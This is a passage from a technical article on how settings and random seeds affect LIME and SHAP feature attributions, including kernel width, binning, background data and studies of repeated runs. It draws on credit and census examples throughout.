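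The width also depends on how the analyst encodes the table, because the code calculates it from the number of columns. Patel's twelve features would give a width of 2.6, and the same features encoded as 106 indicator columns would give 7.7. Other packages set their own defaults, so a paper that reports "LIME with default settings" needs to name the package. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the same library but passes a width of 25, at which a binned copy that differs from a sixteen-feature applicant on every feature still has a weight of 0.99. Xplique, another explanation toolkit, uses a width of 45, 150 copies and a ridge penalty of 2.

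### Number of copies, ridge penalty and feature selection

If the regression has no penalty, the number of copies affects only the sampling error. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$, which pulls the coefficients $\beta_j$ towards zero. The library uses $\lambda=1$. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model with 5,000 copies and could not distinguish the results with this penalty from those without one, whereas $\lambda=1000$ visibly shrank the coefficients.

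The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the total weight of the copies. With sixteen binned features and the default width, the 5,000 copies have a total weight of about 2,600, and the penalty shrinks each coefficient by well under 1%. At a width of 0.5, their expected total weight is about 0.0003, not counting the original input, which the software always includes with weight 1. The penalty then dominates, and LIME returns practically zero for every feature. An analyst who narrows the kernel therefore has to substantially lower the penalty or raise the number of copies.

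LIME's default "auto" mode for feature selection adds features one at a time when the user asks for six or fewer. When the user asks for more, it first fits all features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and input value. Asking for six features instead of ten therefore changes the selection method as well as the length of the list. With binning on, every input value is 1, so the product is just the coefficient. With binning off, the input value is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so an applicant with exactly average income has a product of zero for income. If the user asks for ten features and the table has more, income is among the first features dropped, even if its coefficient is large.

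Dropping a feature in LIME affects the remaining features less than SHAP's penalty does. Because LIME samples features independently, the remaining coefficients have the same large-sample values with or without the dropped feature. In a finite sample, features near the cut-off can still be selected in one run and dropped in another, as happens under SHAP's penalty. Setting `feature_selection` to "none" keeps all features.

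### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients of default tabular LIME settle on a fixed vector as the number of copies grows. They assume that all features are continuous, that the model's output is bounded over the range of the training data, and that the explained input lies in that range. They also leave out the ridge penalty and feature selection. With $z_j=1$ for copies that share the input's bin on feature $j$, their formula for the limit simplifies to

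$$\beta_j=\mathbb E_\pi[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E_\pi[f\mid z_j=0],$$

where $\mathbb E_\pi$ is an average that uses the kernel weights. If savings have a coefficient of 0.12, copies with savings in Alice's quartile have a refusal probability 12 percentage points higher, on average, than copies with savings in the other three quartiles. Under the default width the other features range over nearly the whole training data in both averages.

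The theorem also gives a bound on how many copies guarantee a given accuracy, but it is far too loose to use. With ten features, outputs between 0 and 1 and the default width, it requires about $3\times10^{20}$ copies to guarantee with 95% probability that the coefficient vector is within 0.1 of its limit. The evidence that 5,000 copies are enough comes from simulations. Garreau and von Luxburg explained linear models with ten and twenty features 100 times each, and the results clustered around the predicted values. A model with strong interactions could need more copies.

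Since the formula uses only the input's bins, all applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling error. In the linear income model from the first section, if incomes are normally distributed around the average of 40 thousand, binned LIME gives income a coefficient of about 0.18 for an applicant on 80 thousand, 0.04 for one on 41 thousand and −0.04 for one on 39 thousand. With binning off, all three get 0.10. An extra euro changes the model's output by the same amount for all three, and the last coefficient is negative only because 39 thousand is in a lower quartile than 41 thousand.

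The number of bins can make a feature disappear from a LIME explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg drew training data uniformly between −10 and 10 on ten features and explained a linear model at a central point. The coefficients were clearly nonzero with four bins, but all were near zero with five. With five bins, the middle one is centred on 0 and the other four also average 0, so the feature has the same average inside and outside the point's bin, and its coefficient is near zero however strongly the model uses it. With four bins, a point just above 0 is in a bin centred on 2.5, while the other three average −0.83.

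For a linear model, the kernel width drops out of the limit altogether. It matters once features interact. Suppose that a model has two features, and that savings in Alice's bin raise the refusal probability by 0.3 if the loan is also in her bin and lower it by 0.2 if the loan is in another bin. The coefficient for savings is then

$$0.3\,\alpha-0.2\,(1-\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+3e^{-1/(2w^2)}},$$

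where $\alpha$ is the weighted share of copies with the loan in Alice's bin. A width of 0.5 gives 0.16, the default of 1.06 gives −0.03, and a very wide kernel gives −0.075. At a width of 0.85 the coefficient is zero, although savings change the refusal probability whatever the size of the loan. Garreau and von Luxburg observed the same kind of sign change when they varied the width for a smooth regression model trained on wine data, and called it worrying.

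They also write that every coefficient tends to zero as the width shrinks. This cannot be true of the limit they derived, because a linear model's coefficients do not depend on the width, and in the savings example the narrow limit is 0.3. Coefficients do vanish at very small widths in their experiments, but those experiments keep the ridge penalty, which produces this effect.

In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that an influential feature can vanish from LIME's explanation even when the model is linear. Their assumptions differ from the library's defaults: the perturbed copies come from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, the bins are its exact quantiles, and the kernel uses the distance between actual values instead of counting bins. Under these assumptions and without a regularization penalty, they proved that each coefficient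 converges to the model's own coefficient multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel width.

That factor is zero when the centre of the weighted neighbourhood is at the middle of the input's bin, because the copies inside and outside the bin then have the same average. For a standard normal feature with the value 0.5, the bin runs from 0 to 0.67 and its middle is 0.34. The weighted centre is $0.5/(1+w^2)$, which equals 0.34 at a width of about 0.69. Garreau and von Luxburg showed the effect on $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with eight further features that the model ignores. At a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features have equal influence. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero and the first was not.

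The result is a reason for caution with custom kernels and modified versions of LIME. As they note in their later paper, changing only the width in default LIME cannot reduce a feature's coefficient to zero when the model being explained is linear and uses that feature. It can do so when the model has interactions.

### Agreement between runs and local fit

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) presents a method for setting LIME's kernel width automatically. It describes a trade-off in which a wider kernel makes repeated runs agree more but makes the line fit the model less well around the input.

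A narrow kernel makes runs disagree because few copies keep any real weight. One can express this as an effective number of copies, $(\sum\pi)^2/\sum\pi^2$, the number of equally weighted copies that would give an average about the same precision. With binning off and the sampling centred on the input, it is about

$$n\left[1-\frac{1}{(1+w^2)^2}\right]^{d/2}.$$

For 5,000 copies and sixteen features, this comes to:

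| Kernel width | Effective copies |
|---|---|
| 3 (default) | 4,600 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |

The regression has to estimate seventeen numbers (sixteen coefficients and an intercept). It can do that well with 4,600 effective copies, but hardly at all with one or two.

Local fit, by contrast, usually falls as $s$ increases. The library reports it as $R^2$, the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the line accounts for. In the cubic example, $R^2$ is above 99.9% at $s=0.1$, 93% at $s=0.5$ and zero at $s=1$.

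The trade-off is common but does not always hold. In the cubic example, a narrow neighbourhood gives both a better fit and a more consistent slope, with a standard error of 0.0009 at $s=0.1$ for 5,000 copies drawn from it. This happens because there is only one feature and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. With many features, the loss of effective copies outweighs this advantage, and a model whose output jumps, such as a decision tree, may not be close to linear at any scale.

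The main objection to choosing a width by stability is that a poor explanation can get a high stability score if repeated runs all produce it. At $s=2$, repeated runs on the cubic model return slopes between about 8 and 10, and never a negative one, although the output falls as $x$ increases past 0. Too narrow a kernel can also give consistent results. At a width of 0.5 with sixteen binned features, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients to almost exactly zero on every run.

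Also requiring a minimum $R^2$ rules out some of these cases but not all. For the cubic model, $R^2$ rises again after $s=1$, to 46% at $s=2$, and approaches 60% for very wide neighbourhoods. A threshold of 40% would therefore accept the slope of +9. The analyst needs to decide beforehand how large a change the explanation should cover. Someone advising Alice on whether to borrow five hundred euros less needs a much narrower neighbourhood than someone describing how the lender treats small and large loans.

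### Text and images

For text and images, LIME needs no training data or quartiles, because it makes each copy by removing words or image patches from the input. The analyst chooses how to divide the input into pieces and what replaces the removed ones. By default, the text explainer removes all occurrences of a word together, and the image explainer fills a removed patch with that patch's average colour.

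The image explainer also measures distance differently. It uses 1,000 copies and cosine distance, with a kernel width of 0.25. A copy that keeps $k$ of $D$ pieces is at a distance of $1-\sqrt{k/D}$ from the original, so its weight depends on the share of pieces it keeps. A copy that keeps half of its pieces has a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has a weight of 0.02. The text explainer has a kernel width of 25 but multiplies its distances by 100, so its kernel is the same.

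LIME's text and image explainers still sample different neighbourhoods. The text explainer first draws the number of words to remove, with every number equally likely. For a review with twenty distinct words, about one copy in twenty therefore lacks exactly one of them. The image explainer gives each patch a 50% chance of staying. For an image with fifty patches, nearly all copies keep between 18 and 32, and a copy that lacks only one or two practically never occurs. The explanation therefore describes how the model responds when about half of the image's patches are blanked out, and changing the kernel width cannot add the missing copies that are close to the original.

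The division into patches also depends on a random seed, and the library draws a new one for each explanation unless the user fixes it. Two runs on the same image may therefore divide it into patches with different borders, in which case their coefficients refer to different features.

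## Repeated runs with the model and settings held fixed

Theory identifies the sources of random error, but how often that error changes an explanation depends on the model and the data. Researchers measure it by running the explainer several times on the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues did this for SHAP on four tabular datasets:

| Dataset | Model predicts | Rows | Features | Cases explained |
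|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | bad credit risk | 988 | 16 | 198 |
| Diabetes | onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 | 79 |
| ACS Income | income above $50,000 | 45,960 | 8 | 9,192 |
| Give Me Some Credit | serious payment trouble within two years | 45,000 | 10 | 9,000 |

The experiments used five types of model, each trained on every dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small trees), a plain neural network, and FT-Transformer, a more elaborate neural network for tabular data.

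They used separate random seeds for training the model and for drawing the 100 background rows. To measure the effect of the background, they kept one trained model and drew five sets of rows, which gives ten pairs of runs for every case. To measure the effect of training, they retrained the model with new seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, and redrawing the background changed them more on the two large ones. Disagreement after retraining is not necessarily an error, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. The results below all come from reruns on a single trained model.

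On German Credit the KernelSHAP runs also differ in their sampled coalitions, so the results for that dataset mix the two errors.

### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose two runs give an applicant these attributions:

| Feature | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Loan amount | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Loan duration | 0.019 | 0.020 |

The Euclidean distance between them is

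$$\sqrt{0.002^2+0.002^2+0.001^2+0.001^2}\approx 0.003,$$

which makes the runs look practically identical. Yet the leading feature has changed, and loan duration has replaced loan amount in the top three. If run B had instead doubled every number in run A, the distance would be 0.077, about 24 times as large, and the ranking would be the same.

Hwang and colleagues therefore add two measures based on ranks, with features sorted by absolute attribution. The top-$k$ Jaccard distance compares the sets $P$ and $Q$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features:

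$$1-\frac{|P\cap Q|}{|P\cup Q|}.$$

In the example with $k=3$, the two sets contain four distinct features and share two of them, so the distance is 0.5. With three features per set, the distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on how many features changed. It ignores order within the set, so it isn't affected by the swap at the top.

Rank-biased overlap compares the whole ranking and gives more weight to the top. With $A_\ell$ for the share of features that the two top-$\ell$ lists have in common, it is

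$$S=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d,\qquad p=1-\tfrac1d .$$

The example has $p=0.75$ and overlaps of 0, 1, ⅔ and 1, which gives $S=0.70$. The rank distance is $1-S=0.30$.

### How often the top features changed

FT-Transformer had the highest rates of change in the top three when the background rows were random. For that model, the share of run pairs that disagreed was:

| Dataset | Different top-three set | Different leading feature |
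|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% |

On ACS Income, the top-three set differed in 24% of pairs. On German Credit and Diabetes, most changes happened around third and fourth place, while the top feature stayed the same. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature varied across the five runs for 68% of applicants.

Choosing the 100 rows with CTE, a method that selects rows to resemble the whole training set, helped only partly. The leading feature on Give Me Some Credit still differed in 32% of pairs. In a test on Diabetes with FT-Transformer, the leading feature still differed in 5.2% of pairs with conditional filling, compared with 7.1% with independent filling, although the two estimators also had different sampling settings.

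Runs disagreed much more on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where the regression penalty kept only ten. The top-three sets differed in 78% to 84% of pairs, and two runs shared only about half of the ten features they kept. In roughly two thirds to three quarters of the pairs with different top-three sets, a top-three feature from one run had an attribution of exactly zero in the other. A small sampling error can therefore cause the penalty to remove a top-three feature from the explanation entirely.

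Alice, the applicant from the first section, is case 187 in the German Credit data. Over five runs, the attribution for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088 and its rank from first to sixth. Her number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. Her case is far from typical, because none of her features ranked in the top three in four or more of the five runs, whereas the median applicant had three features that did.

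Five runs give only a rough idea of how one applicant's explanation varies. A feature that ranks first in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not ranking first in any of the five.

### Comparison with random explanations

A distance of 0.3 or 0.5 is hard to judge in isolation, so Hwang and colleagues compared the results with distances between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, they distribute a total attribution of $T=0.4$ at random over the features, using a Dirichlet distribution. The typical distance between two such explanations is

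$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-h)}{\kappa+1}},\qquad h=\rho^2/r+(1-\rho)^2/(d-r),$$

where the top $r$ features receive a share $\rho$ of the total on average, and a larger $\kappa$ means less random variation. They varied $\rho$ and $\kappa$ and took the lowest result as the threshold. For ten features it is 0.125.

With 100 background rows, so few pairs of runs exceeded this threshold that the rate rounds to 0% for every dataset and model. This is weak evidence of stability, because the threshold uses the same total of 0.4 everywhere. If all ten attributions for an applicant flipped from +0.01 to −0.01, the distance would be only 0.063. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from those for the full training data, so the threshold is more than ten times the average error.

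For ranks, they used the Mallows model, which gives a central ranking the highest probability and multiplies that probability by $q$ for each pair of features that another ranking puts in reverse order. They set $q$ to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and again took the lowest average distance as the threshold. For the top three features on German Credit, the threshold is 0.298. Replacing one of the three features, the smallest possible change to the set, gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so every change of membership exceeds the threshold. The share of pairs "above the baseline" is therefore just the share whose top-three sets differ.

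The reference rankings also disagree with each other more than most of the SHAP runs do. With more than a handful of features, the chance that two draws from the Mallows model have the same top-three set is approximately

$$\frac{(1-q)^2(1-q^3)}{(1+q^2)(1+q^3)},$$

which is 43% at $q=0.3$. Two random rankings from even the mildest version of the reference thus have different top-three sets 57% of the time, compared with 49% for SHAP on Give Me Some Credit. Across the models and the three methods that draw actual rows, the rate on that dataset ranged from 10% to 65%, so only the highest values are above the reference's own rate.

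Hwang and colleagues caution that the reference bands are not confidence intervals and that exceeding one is not a significance test. The ten pairs for each case also come from only five runs, so they are not independent observations. The plain rates are easier to interpret. If half of all reruns change the top three reasons, that matters to an applicant regardless of the result for a random ranking.

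The reference is more informative when applied to a whole ranking, as in their score for single cases. Only 0.2% of draws from the Mallows model produce rankings that disagree as much as Alice's five runs. The figure is 68% for the median German Credit applicant.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 23% to 42% of pairs for the decision tree and the two neural networks had a rank-biased overlap above the threshold.

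### Confident predictions

A confident prediction doesn't always have a more stable explanation than an uncertain one. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with uncertain ones, between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally differed more between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit, explanations of the confident ones varied as much or more with several model types. Alice's refusal, with a probability of 0.94, is also a confident prediction.

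A likely reason is that SHAP attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction over the background, not its difference from 0.5. Only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment trouble. If a model's average output is close to that, the ten attributions for an applicant with a predicted risk of 3% add up to about −0.04. Many of them will be tiny, so a small error can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues also suggest small attributions as a possible explanation, but their comparison does not show that the rarity of the outcome is the cause.

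### More background rows

Runs agree more when they use more background rows, as the square-root rule implies. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs of runs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to nearly zero when the whole training set was used as background.

On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with the full training set as background for the two neural networks. Those runs no longer differed in their background rows, so the remaining disagreement probably comes from sampling coalitions. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, blamed the same source for differences between KernelSHAP runs with identical settings. According to them, the software first includes all coalitions that keep or drop only one feature, continues to larger groups while the budget allows, and draws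 the rest at random. For one case in a dataset of bean measurements, also with sixteen features, they ran it 20 times with 200 coalitions and kept four features each time. The selected sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. (This must be an average over pairs of runs, because the formula they print, which compares all 20 sets at once, cannot produce 0.74.)

Before these studies, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the background on its own in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions and explained it with DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks that does not sample coalitions. For each background size, they drew 100 backgrounds, used each to rank 21 clinical variables by total absolute attribution over 13,476 admissions, and compared every pair of rankings.

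The score for comparing two rankings is adapted from BLEU, a machine translation score that counts matching word sequences. Each ranking is split into quarters. For each quarter, $p$ is the share of neighbouring pairs in one ranking that are also neighbours, in the same order, in the same quarter of the other ranking. The score is the average of $p^{1/4}$ over the four quarters. A quarter that reads a, b, c in one ranking and a, c, b in the other scores zero, because neither "a, b" nor "b, c" appears as a neighbouring pair in the second.

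| Background rows | Average | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.478 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.619 |
| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.476 | 0.624 | 0.818 |

The middle of the ranking was the least stable part. The second quarter had an average score of 0.269. A quarter with five or six variables scores at least 0.67 if it has any matching pair, so at least 60% of comparisons had no match in the second quarter. The quarters still contained mostly the same variables, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.868 for 100 rows and 0.924 for 1,000. The remaining uncertainty was mainly about the order within each quarter.

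The variance of the attributions themselves, summed over all variables, fell by a factor of about 13 when the background grew tenfold, roughly in line with the factor of 10 expected from theory. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a background as is practical. They studied only one dataset and one network, and a ranking over thousands of admissions doesn't show how stable one patient's list is.

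### Repeated runs of LIME

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual inputs and recorded how often it selected each feature. LIME selected the same three words in every run for a newsgroup message being classified as electronics or cryptography, but its selections varied between runs for several synthetic cases.

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021), which introduced the LEAF toolkit, measures stability as reiteration similarity, the average Jaccard similarity between the feature sets that repeated runs select for the same case. The study used 50 runs on each of 100 cases, for four datasets and six types of model. SHAP was perfectly stable on the dataset with ten features, where its sample limit covered all coalitions, but LIME was not. SHAP also varied on the datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, and the study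 concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

This perfect score differs from the result for Give Me Some Credit, which also has ten features, because the reruns changed different things. SHAP could agree perfectly in the LEAF test only if every run used the same background, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run. Anyone who claims that SHAP is stable therefore has to specify which random choices changed between runs.

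The same qualification applies to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), in which Conti, Parafita and Brando ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets, with the same background data and number of samples for both. They estimated the distribution of each feature's attribution over the runs and counted how many top-ranked features had clearly separate distributions. If the distributions are normal with equal spread, their threshold requires the means of two features to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a single run would reverse the features' order about 3% of the time, assuming independent errors.

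For a random forest, SHAP separated more top features than LIME in every case on two of the datasets, where SHAP's attributions were identical across runs to the precision of the computer's output. On the other two datasets, LIME separated at least as many top features as SHAP in 36% and 16% of cases. These results support SHAP's advantage when the background data is fixed, but they don't measure the error from choosing that data at random.

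For images, the number of pieces strongly affects how well repeated runs agree. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They kept the division into pieces fixed and drew new copies for each run. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.432 with Quickshift, a standard method for dividing photographs, and 0.975 with a grid of sixteen rectangles. When they divided the page into text boxes and cut the remaining area into finer and finer grids, the correlation fell steadily from 0.875 to 0.615. With more pieces, there are more coefficients to estimate from the same number of copies.

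Patel calls the spread between LIME reruns the seed-noise floor and uses it to judge whether changing a setting has a real effect.

### Repeatable explanations that are wrong

Reruns measure how much single runs vary around their average, but not how far that average is from the value the user wants. Several of these studies contain examples where that gap is large.

K-means backgrounds are the main SHAP example of a setting that changes the target quantity. They greatly reduced the differences between runs, but their explanations often differed from those based on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of explanations with k-means backgrounds had a different top-three set from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE. A lender who chose the background method with the best agreement between runs would have chosen the one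 whose explanations differed most often from the full-data ones. The decision tree gives the clearest comparison because, for some neural networks, the sampled and full-data runs did not reproduce the same model output, so their differences may have other causes.

Kelodjou and colleagues removed KernelSHAP's coalition randomness by using only complete groups of coalitions. The version that needs the least computation uses only coalitions that keep one feature or drop one feature, and it returns the same result every time. They compared it with exact SHAP values using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the method does no better than giving every feature the same attribution. The average $R^2$ was 0.99 for a random forest on Boston housing data but 0.02 for a random forest on credit-card data, where they tested ten cases. The method suits models with few interactions, but users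 can't tell from its repeatability whether a given model is one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on synthetic data for which they knew which features determined the class. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the class. They trained a random forest on these data and explained one point per region. In three of the regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the regions from one another instead of those that determined the class locally. Narrowing the sampling tenfold in one region led LIME to select the correct features, whereas more runs with the original setting would only have repeated the error.

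In their last example, they trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. LIME consistently selected race and age among its top five features over 50 runs. They considered these explanations trustworthy because the selection varied little between runs and was the same for both defendants they tested. This conclusion deserves caution because their synthetic data show that consistent selection is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. The explanations also describe the random forest, since the researchers had no access to COMPAS itself.

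Telnoff and colleagues measured correctness separately by blacking out the highest-ranked pieces and tracking the model's output. Dividing the page into text boxes plus one piece for everything else gave a high correlation between runs, 0.875, but the worst deletion score of the nine divisions. Its area under the deletion curve was 0.359, compared with 0.031 for text boxes alone. Because the pieces differ in size, the scores are only roughly comparable, but a high correlation between runs did not guarantee a good deletion score.

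Simpler explanations may also be more repeatable because they leave out detail. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested LIME variants on eight tabular datasets and found that linear explanations were highly stable but too simple, while more flexible ones fitted the model better but varied more between runs. Conti and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which a method gets a perfect stability score by always returning the same arbitrary numbers.

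They also warn that an unstable ranking doesn't prove a method is bad. If the true contributions of savings and loan amount are 0.050 and 0.049, even an accurate explainer with a small random error will often swap them. The order changes between runs, but the scores still show that the two features matter about equally, which a ranked list can't show.

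## Experiments that change one setting at a time

Rerunning an explainer with the same settings measures how much its attributions vary when nothing has changed. To find out whether a setting matters, an experimenter has to change only that setting and check whether the attributions vary more than they do in those reruns. Patel did this for the way a dataset represents age.

### Binning age in a frozen model

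The model is a random forest of 200 trees that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, using the UCI Adult data from the 1994 US census. Patel trained it once on data from 32,561 people and confirmed at the end that no tree had changed. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for 120 people from the test set, first with their exact ages and then with each age replaced by the midpoint of a bin.

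There were three, five or ten bins, either equally wide or holding about equal numbers of people (quantile bins). With three equal-width bins, everyone under 41.3 counts as 29.2 years old. With three quantile bins, everyone from 44 to 90 counts as 67. Each three-bin scheme changes a person's age by 6.4 years on average.

Binning hardly affected the predictions. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random high earner above a random low earner, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst.

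### The seed-noise floor

Let $a_s$ be the age attribution for one person with exact ages and random seed $s$, and $b_s$ the attribution with binned ages and the same seed. Patel compares

$$\text{effect of binning}=\operatorname*{median}_{s}\,|b_s-a_s|\qquad\text{with}\qquad\text{seed-noise floor}=\operatorname*{median}_{s<t}\,|a_s-a_t| .$$

The floor is how far the attribution moves when only the seed changes. Patel used three seeds for KernelSHAP and five for LIME. The medians over the 120 people were:

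| Bins for age | SHAP change | Ratio to SHAP's floor | LIME change | Ratio to LIME's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5 equal-width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3 quantile | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5 quantile | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10 quantile | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| None (floor) | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.00226 | 1 |

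SHAP's age attribution changed by more than its floor in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. The two methods report attributions in different units, so only the ratios can be compared between them. LIME's count also depends on the scale. On Patel's common scale, where each attribution is a share of the total, LIME's attribution changed by more than its floor only with three equal-width bins.

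Binning can affect LIME even when the ratio is below 1. The binned and unbinned runs share a seed, so they use the same altered copies, and much of the sampling error cancels when one attribution is subtracted from the other. The floor compares runs with different seeds, where nothing cancels. LIME's change of 0.0001 with ten equal-width bins is therefore probably a fairly precise measurement of a very small effect. The ratio compares the effect with the noise that someone would see if they ran LIME once before binning and once after, with new random draws. With five or more bins, that person could not tell the effect from the noise.

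The answer also depends on how much computation each method gets. Each KernelSHAP explanation used up to 60,000 model inputs, while LIME used 5,000. If LIME's error falls with the square root of the number of copies, 60,000 copies would lower its floor to about 0.00065, and its attribution would exceed the floor in four conditions instead of two. With 2.7 times as much computation, KernelSHAP could have evaluated all 4,096 coalitions. Its coalition error would then have been zero, so any effect would have exceeded the floor.

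SHAP's floor is also low because Patel's seeds vary the coalitions but apparently not the 40 background rows. Suppose the age attributions from single background rows have a standard deviation of 0.05. Two analysts who each drew their own 40 rows would then typically get attributions about 0.0075 apart, and only the coarsest equal-width binning changed SHAP's attribution by more than that. The result of six out of six therefore holds when the background rows are fixed, but might not hold if an analyst redraws them.

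### Rankings and magnitudes

Binning barely changed the order of the features. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979 for both methods in every condition. With twelve features, swapping two adjacent features gives a correlation of 0.993, and moving one feature by two places gives 0.979. The lowest median came from SHAP with three equal-width bins, where age itself changed rank for 80% of the people.

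Two LIME runs that differed only in their seed had a median correlation of 0.944 between their feature rankings. If all twelve features had swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would have been higher, at 0.958. LIME's feature order varies more when only the seed changes than when age is binned and the seed stays the same.

The median overlap between the top three features was 100% in every condition, and Patel concludes from this that the top of the ranking never changes. But a median of 100% only shows that at least half of the people kept the same three features. The 2026 study of repeated SHAP runs by Hwang, Lee and colleagues reported the share of pairs with a different top three, which would have been more informative here too.

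The sizes of the attributions changed more than their order. With three equal-width bins, age's share of the total absolute SHAP attribution shifted by about five percentage points for the median person. Depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class but had a change in SHAP's age attribution larger than 95% of the changes between reruns. A developer who checks only whether the model is still accurate after binning would not notice this. Someone who reads the explanation as a shortlist of reasons would mostly see no difference, but someone who uses the numbers to judge how much age mattered could reach a different conclusion.

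### What the binned runs explain

Patel shows that binning changes the inputs the model receives under KernelSHAP, so these results don't compare how sensitive the two explainers are to an irrelevant detail. Suppose the person is 35 and a background row has the age 60. Each composite input takes its age from either the person or the row, and the binning step then turns 35 into 29.2 or 60 into 53.5. The model would have received the same inputs if the analyst had binned the person and the background beforehand.

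In symbols, let $q$ be the function that bins age and leaves the other features alone, and $B$ the background. Then

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)).$$

The left side explains the model with a binning step built in, and the right side explains the original model using binned values for both the person and the background data. Patel computed both sides for twelve people under two binning schemes, and they matched exactly in every case. Binning therefore changes the quantity SHAP estimates, and part of the change in attribution reflects the model's real response to a different age. An experiment that keeps the model fixed and bins its input cannot separate that response from an effect of the explainer alone.

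This equivalence does not hold for LIME. LIME draws its copies and fits its line using exact ages, but the model that produces the outputs receives binned ages. LIME therefore fits a straight line to outputs that change with age in steps. When Patel instead binned the data before giving them to LIME, the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

Binning age can reverse the sign of its SHAP attribution, as a simple model shows. Suppose the probability of a high income rises by 0.005 per year of age, and ages are normally distributed with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 14. SHAP gives a 41-year-old an age attribution of $0.005\times(41-39)=0.010$. With three equal-width bins, the model treats this person as 29.2 years old and the average age becomes 40.4, so the attribution is $0.005\times(29.2-40.4)=-0.056$. Both methods describe the binned model correctly, but LIME's slope for the same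 person falls only from 0.005 to about 0.004 per year, because a line fitted through the binned model's steps is nearly as steep as the original line.

Patel offers three possible reasons why SHAP responded 3 to 14 times as strongly as LIME on the common scale. First, SHAP's attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average, so a change in output has to appear in them, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. Second, LIME's line may average over the steps. Third, LIME's noise may hide an effect of similar size.

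The third reason, noise, is less convincing than the others. Noise can explain why LIME did not exceed its floor, but it tends to increase a median absolute change, so it cannot easily explain why LIME's changes were so small. The data give the first reason some support, because changes in SHAP's age attribution correlated with the size of changes in the prediction (0.42 to 0.76), while changes in LIME's hardly did. Patel proposes testing the second reason by narrowing LIME's kernel. If LIME averages over the steps, the effect of binning should appear once the neighbourhood is narrower than a bin.

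The numbers come from one feature, one dataset and one type of model, and they depend on how the bins are coded. With five equal-width bins, coding each bin by its median age instead of its midpoint raised SHAP's normalized change from 0.0092 to 0.0122 and lowered LIME's from 0.0026 to 0.0005.

### LIME's own bins

By default, LIME also bins numeric features into quartiles, so age is already binned in the control condition unless the experimenter turns this setting off. Patel turned it off for the main experiment and tested it in a separate run. The median local $R^2$ was about 0.545 with LIME's binning off and 0.62 with it on.

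The linear model fits better with the default setting, but this does not make the explanation better, because the coefficient for age now compares one quartile with the rest instead of giving a slope. The better fit does not help an analyst who wants to know the effect of one more year of age.

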